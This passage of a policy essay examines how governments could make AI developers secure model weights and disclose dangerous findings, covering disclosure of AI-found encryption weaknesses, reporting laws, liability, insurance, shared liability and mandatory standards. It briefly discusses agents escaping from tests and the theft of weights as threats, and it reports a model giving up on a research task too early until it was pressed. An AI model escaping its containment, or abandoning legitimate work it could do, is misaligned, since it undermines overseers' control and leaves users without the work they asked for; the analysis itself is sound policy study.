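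Even a vague warning helps attackers to some extent, because they learn from it that there is something to find. Anthropic's work on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, suggests that this knowledge can matter. Its researchers asked Mythos Preview to improve the known attacks, but at first the model judged the task impossible and stopped trying. After a researcher told it that models tended to give up too soon and kept asking it for new ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is impractical and works only on a version of AES with seven of its ten rounds, so AES itself is still safe. But anyone with a capable model now has a good reason to keep pressing it for weaknesses in older encryption.

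The December warnings also narrowed attackers' search by revealing that the weaknesses are mathematical and don't affect the new standards. Attackers can look for further clues in the NSA's guidance, which tells operators to remove several unapproved methods but suggests 3,072-bit RSA, a larger version of a common encryption method, as a stopgap. The guidance doesn't say that any of these methods is broken, so such clues could mislead attackers as easily as help them.

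Vagueness harms everyone else too. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026), without details, people spread rumours that common encryption was already broken and that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in security companies soared. An organisation that doesn't know which algorithm is weak also can't tell which of its systems to replace first.

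Mallory Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, draws a different lesson from the rumours. She argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and points out that even the announcement of CIRG's existence fed the speculation. Waiting is good advice when a full explanation is only days away, as it was for the lattice attack. It is harder to follow when a weakness may have to stay secret for years, because users who hear nothing have less reason to hurry.

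The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts caution about publishing a discovery but opposes slowing down the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that such discoveries won't stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but two companies have separately discovered weaknesses, which supports the argument. Both are now strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to attack widely used cryptography. These safeguards may also hinder academics who test encryption.

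Independent reviewers can reduce the need to choose between secrecy and publication by judging how serious a discovery is while the method stays private, as CIRG did for two weeks in November. A company that warned the world about every unchecked result would soon raise false alarms, but checking takes time. Mythos Preview took a week to find its AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

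CIRG also wants AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies tried to break them. Users would then know which systems they could switch to with some confidence, and attackers would learn little except which systems aren't worth their time.

### Duties to notify governments

President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the federal government. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The director of national intelligence invoked it when the companies explained their discoveries.

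Some states and the European Union have gone further. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching a set amount of training computation, and must report serious incidents without undue delay.

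These laws mostly cover incidents, large models and risk assessments. None clearly requires a developer to tell a government that its model has found a weakness in other people's encryption if nobody has yet used the weakness to do harm.

Governments and companies have informally adopted parts of O'Brien and colleagues' proposal. In the cryptography case, the developers reported to the government, agencies advised the people who run vulnerable systems, and outside experts reviewed at least the lattice results. But Congress does not appear to have appointed a permanent coordinator or required developers to report dangerous capabilities to one. Developers still largely decide whether and when to report. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they have not published the discovery dates, so the public can't check.

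## Liability, insurance and mandatory standards

Requiring developers to report incidents does little to change what weak security costs them. Governments have four main ways to make developers take account of harm to others. They can let victims sue for damages, require developers to buy insurance, set a mandatory security standard, or pay for some of the security themselves. Each option requires different information, some of which is very hard to get when the harm begins with a stolen file.

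| Method | What a court, insurer or regulator must be able to observe |
|---|---|
| Damages | Whether a theft or escape happened, whose model did the harm and often how careful its developer was |
| Compulsory insurance | Everything a court needs to award damages, and the developer's security beforehand |
| Mandatory standard | The developer's current security, and which measures work |
| Public provision | Which measures work, and whether developers use them |

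### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Strict liability makes it pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts have long applied strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

In the invented example of security spending, a theft costs the developer $5 billion and everyone else $100 billion. The developer would spend about $230 million on security, while $535 million would be best for everyone together. If courts traced every theft and the developer could always pay, strict liability would make it bear the full $105 billion, so it would spend the $535 million.

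A negligence rule could achieve the same result. If a court decided that reasonable care meant spending $535 million, a developer that complied would pay about $540 million, including its own remaining expected losses. A developer that spent less would have to cover everyone's losses, which would cost it at least $635 million on average.

To judge negligence, a court must decide how much security was reasonable, and most of the evidence is on the developer's servers. Strict liability avoids that question and also covers decisions that judges can hardly assess, such as whether to train a dangerous model at all. But even careful developers would have to pay for thefts by foreign intelligence services, which Anthropic thinks no frontier developer can currently stop. That might discourage companies from building models that also benefit the public, for example by finding flaws in widely used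 software.

### Harm that passes through a criminal

The victim is usually harmed by a thief or dishonest customer rather than directly by the developer. A court may therefore decide that the criminal's choice caused the harm, not the developer's carelessness. It is more likely to hold the developer responsible if the crime was foreseeable, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock and a burglar walks in. AI companies would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a theft, because their own safety frameworks describe the danger in detail. This could tempt them to write vaguer frameworks.

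The difficulty of proof depends on how the harm happened. Proof is easiest when an agent escapes from a test, because no criminal is involved and the developer has records of what the agent did. Hugging Face, for example, learned within days who had broken into its systems. When a customer misuses a hosted model, the developer may still have the customer's requests. When someone runs stolen weights on private machines, there may be no evidence. Liability is therefore better suited to containment failures than to theft.

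Lawmakers could shift some of the burden of proof to developers. For instance, once a victim showed that an attacker had used a stolen model, the developer might have to prove that its security had been adequate. In October 2026, a Democrat in the House of Representatives proposed draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Making lawsuits easier would not address thefts that nobody discovers.

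### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the damages it owes. Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that no AI company could cover the worst disasters alone. The paper compares these disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Victims bear the losses a company can't pay for, and the company has no financial reason to prevent those losses.

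Suppose the developer in the example can lose at most $20 billion, made up of $5 billion from the theft itself and $15 billion in damages. The table shows how much it would spend on security if courts made it pay damages after every theft or only after one in ten.

| When the developer pays for harm to others | Best spending for the developer | Risk of theft | Expected loss to others |
|---|---|---|---|
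| Never | $230 million | 2% | $2 billion |
| After one theft in ten, up to $15 billion | $256 million | 1.5% | $1.5 billion |
| After every theft, up to $15 billion | $370 million | 0.5% | $500 million |
| After every theft, in full | $535 million | 0.1% | $95 million |

Even with perfect tracing, the developer spends $165 million less on security than would be best for everyone. If most thefts go undetected, liability hardly changes its behaviour. Courts sometimes use punitive damages to make up for cases that never reach them, but these damages don't help when the developer has no money left to pay.

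Steven Shavell analysed this problem in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) and found that negligence can work better than strict liability when a defendant has limited assets. In the example, if courts trace every theft and require $450 million of security, complying costs the developer about $461 million, including the remaining risk to itself. Ignoring the rule costs at least $469 million, so the developer complies and the risk falls to 0.2%. If courts instead required the ideal $535 million, the developer would do better to spend $370 million and accept the chance of bankruptcy, so the lower requirement produces more security.

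Google could pay far more than $20 billion, so the problem is less severe for the richest developers. They could still limit what victims can claim by putting a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets.

### Compulsory insurance

Many countries require drivers to have insurance, partly because a driver can easily cause more damage than he can pay for. A law could likewise require AI developers to carry insurance for harm they cause to others. Victims would then receive compensation even if the developer went bankrupt.

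Whether insurance would also improve security depends on how well the insurer can observe it. In the example, ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, full cover for the $100 billion of outside losses would cost about $2 billion for a developer that spends $230 million on security, but only $95 million for one that spends $535 million. A developer whose insurer inspected its security would therefore be willing to spend the extra $305 million.

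If the insurer charged every developer the same premium, the developer would have no reason to spend more than $230 million on security. Without insurance, it would spend $370 million if courts traced every theft. Compulsory insurance without good inspections could therefore compensate victims while making thefts more likely.

Insurers would also find it hard to price this risk because they have no data on attacks with stolen frontier models. One theft could lead to losses at thousands of companies at once, and few insurers would promise to pay $100 billion. Insurers also try to avoid covering attacks backed by states, the attackers that worry AI developers most. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude certain losses from these attacks. A compulsory policy with such an exclusion would not cover many of the most serious thefts.

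### Shared residual liability

Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that if one AI company causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the rest of the industry should have to make up the difference. American insurers already have a similar arrangement through state guaranty associations, which pay claims when a member becomes insolvent. Each AI company's share would depend on how risky it was, according to a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

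The main attraction of shared liability is that it would give companies a reason to watch each other. Suppose four competitors together owe the $85 billion that the developer in the example can't pay. If the developer increased its security spending from $370 million to $535 million, its own expected losses would fall by only $81 million, leaving it more than $80 million worse off. The four competitors' expected losses would fall by $344 million, so they could pay the developer to make the change and still be far better off. This is the kind of bargain Coase described, and it is much easier to arrange among five companies than with millions of possible victims.

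The companies might agree on minimum practices and outside audits, or share tools that make models safer. They could also set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and give more cover to members with better security. Friedman thinks companies could do this faster and with more expertise than a regulator. He suggests a legal exemption in case such agreements conflict with competition law.

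Shared liability might also make companies careless, because others would pay part of the bill. He would prefer that competitors pay nothing until the responsible company has exhausted its own resources, so that it has as much to lose as before. But he worries that letting a company fail could interrupt important safety work or hand its assets to a less scrupulous buyer. Competitors could instead start paying once the bill reaches a fixed sum, through loans that the responsible company must repay.

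More seriously for security, the suggested formula relies on computing power, model size and revenue, which measure a company's size but not how well it protects its weights. A developer at level 4 on RAND's security scale would owe as much as an equally large one at level 2. Adding a security rating would solve this, but it would require inspections, and competitors are poorly suited to carry them out because they would see each other's secrets.

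Shared liability could make thefts harder to trace. If everyone in the industry has to pay when a theft is discovered, a company that learns of a competitor's loss has a reason to keep quiet. Friedman accepts that his scheme depends on effective liability law. If courts rarely hold the first company responsible, the others have little to fear. American courts would also find it hard to collect from Chinese developers.

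### The precedent of nuclear insurance

The American nuclear industry has worked under a similar scheme for decades. When the industry began, no single insurer would cover the damage a reactor accident might do, so insurers formed pools to share the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to have insurance and limited their total liability. Today a large reactor site must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The two layers together provide about $16 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about any further damage.

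The layer of nuclear liability coverage that operators share has never had to pay a claim. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the insurance pool spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in response to the accident, and it sends teams to inspect its members' plants. Members that run their plants badly face pressure from other members and may pay more for property insurance.

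This supports Friedman's idea that competitors can monitor each other, but it doesn't show that shared liability makes them do it. Operators had been liable for each other's accidents since 1975 but set up the institute only after an accident that threatened the whole industry.

A serious reactor accident is also hard to hide, and everyone knows which company runs the reactor. Unlike an AI model, a reactor can't be stolen by copying it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every plant and keeps inspectors at each operating site, so insurance supplements mandatory standards instead of replacing them. A $16 billion limit would leave most of the $100 billion loss in the AI example unpaid.

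### When a mandatory standard works better

Shavell's "Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety" (1984) argues that regulation works better than liability when companies can't pay for the harm they might cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Both conditions apply when a developer's model weights are stolen. Liability works better when companies know much more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them, as AI developers do.

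A regulator can check a developer's security without waiting for a theft. If the developer in the example had to spend $535 million on effective security before it could sell its model, the risk of theft would fall to 0.1%, even if nobody could detect a theft. However, the regulator has to know roughly how much harm a theft would do. If attackers could download a nearly equivalent model, a theft might cost outsiders only an extra $5 billion. The $535 million requirement would then cost society about $115 million more than letting the developer choose how much to spend. A sensible standard would therefore depend on the model's capabilities and become less strict once comparable weights were public.

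The standard also has to be achievable. Level 3 on RAND's scale is a realistic requirement for today's commercial models, since OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below it. Developers might be able to reach level 4 for unreleased models at a single site. Requiring level 5 for a model that serves millions of people would effectively ban it.

Detailed standards encourage box-ticking. A company may buy every product on an official list while an old copy of its model's weights sits on a forgotten server. A regulator could instead test whether the security works, for example by giving skilled testers an ordinary employee's access and a month to copy a dummy file as large as the real weights. The developer would pass if the testers failed and its staff noticed the attempt. This test is harder to pass with paperwork alone, but it covers only the methods the testers try.

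Mandatory security standards are harder on small developers, because much of the cost of security is the same for a company of any size. A requirement to spend $535 million would take half the revenue of a company that earns about $1 billion. Exempting small companies would protect competition but leave third parties at risk, since a thief can do as much damage with a small company's model as with an equally capable one from Google. Small developers might instead rent space in a shared data centre that already meets the standard, although a successful attack there could expose several models at once.

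### Who would check compliance

Private auditors have security expertise, but a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Evaluators embedded at the developer see more, but they can't punish it. A government agency could have both access and legal power, if politicians let it reach its own conclusions.

The obvious American candidate is CAISI, which already tests models and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A regulator under political pressure might excuse a favoured company or punish an unpopular one, and outsiders couldn't easily tell because most security evidence has to stay secret.

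### Public provision of security

Governments can also pay for research, share intelligence about attackers, check the backgrounds of employees or build secure data centres. These measures don't require anyone to trace a theft or prove fault, and they help small developers, whom a mandatory standard would burden.

Suppose a government paid half of any security spending above the $230 million that the developer would choose anyway. The developer would increase its total spending to $300 million, and the risk of theft would fall from 2% to 1%. The government would pay $35 million, and outsiders would avoid $1 billion of expected losses. But officials would have to make sure that the developer spent the money on security instead of relabelling other work as security, and taxpayers would subsidise some of the world's richest companies.

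Research avoids some of that waste because every developer can use the results. Confidential computing is a good candidate, since level 4 requires it and Brundage said it did not yet work for commercial-size models. Classified intelligence is another, because companies can't buy it. Developers may still use this help poorly, so public provision probably works best alongside a standard.

### Laws and commitments in December 2026

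The EU's AI Act imposes the most direct legal duty, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Companies that follow the code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, are expected to name the attackers their security should stop, including insiders and criminals. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

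The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, more than the $305 million it would save by underspending in the example.

California's law requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by publishing modest rules and following them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with the cost of good security. Theft of weights counts as a reportable critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Ziosi (2026) argues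 in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will matter for AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. A company can use one document for several jurisdictions. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to California's law and also cited the European code.

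The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. When the White House Accord was signed in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord had four commitments but no dates. In December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to these deadlines:

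| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a staff team that watches over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put minimum company standards for the controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance |

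The companies will set the standards themselves. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for setting the standards, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

China's draft export controls, which its commerce ministry proposed in October 2026, are meant to keep technology in China, and controls of this kind don't compensate anyone harmed by a stolen or published model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies and covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreign users' access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which could give Beijing some influence over which new weights Chinese companies publish.

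### Proposals for stronger rules

Several large AI companies now want binding rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Companies would also run their own tests and bring in qualified outsiders, with more scrutiny for riskier models. Governments would set the requirements and have the final say. Microsoft also wants legislation that gives governments powers in advance, escalating from demanding information and extra safeguards to restricting access to computing power.

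Microsoft defended open-weight models in July. That is compatible with its proposal to test frontier models before release, because open models usually trail the frontier. But such testing would come too late to prevent the theft of a model that a company was still using internally.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, businesses that offer AI products and users to secure the systems they control. A hospital with an old, unprotected server is easy to attack whatever AI companies do, and dividing responsibility this way accounts for that. But it could also help a developer shift blame onto a victim.

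In a separate blueprint, OpenAI recommends that Congress build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises the blueprint for listing obligations that are steps in a sequence, with "unstated prerequisites". For instance, companies can't publish comparable safety reports until someone has decided how to measure the risks.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which appeared in November 2026 without an author's name, would give federal agencies six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The levels would draw partly on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check whether the protection against theft and misuse matched each model's hazard level.

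The framework's liability proposal is much narrower, applying to AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, where laws written for traditional weapons can shield developers from lawsuits. Companies could face penalties if they knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented their systems. The proposal would not give a hospital attacked with a stolen commercial model any new right to compensation.

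Congress was considering several other approaches in the second half of 2026. Senators discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). This resembles negligence, but officials could act before anyone was hurt. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). After the Hugging Face intrusion, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

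Amodei has proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve AI, and slower frontier development. These principles regulate what developers do before harm occurs and don't provide a way to compensate victims.

### The case against new mandates

Mandatory testing could slow defenders. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. In an earlier invented example, software owners could repair 1,500 flaws a month with a new model. If a government test delayed their access by two months while open-weight models kept advancing, they would repair 3,000 fewer flaws before attackers caught up. A law that let defenders use the model during the test would avoid much of this loss.

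Some critics accept federal rules but oppose a separate set in each state. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that differing state rules are costly and confusing and that federal law should override them. A single national standard would be cheaper to follow, especially for small developers. But if Congress replaced state laws with a weaker standard, outsiders would lose protection and no state could correct the mistake.

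Others fear that mandates will concentrate power. Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and secure data centres, so rules they support may keep out smaller competitors. This is a reason to examine Microsoft's and OpenAI's proposals carefully, though a rule that benefits a company can also protect the public.

The US government's order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Officials with a general power to block models could also misuse it against a company that had offended them. To guard against this, the anonymous framework limits examiners to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions, but governments often interpret national security broadly.

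These objections apply less to a rule that only requires developers to protect weights they have chosen not to publish. Such a rule would not have to delay releases or give officials control over what a model may output, and open-weight developers could still publish. It would still put inspectors inside private companies, and small developers would need help paying to comply.
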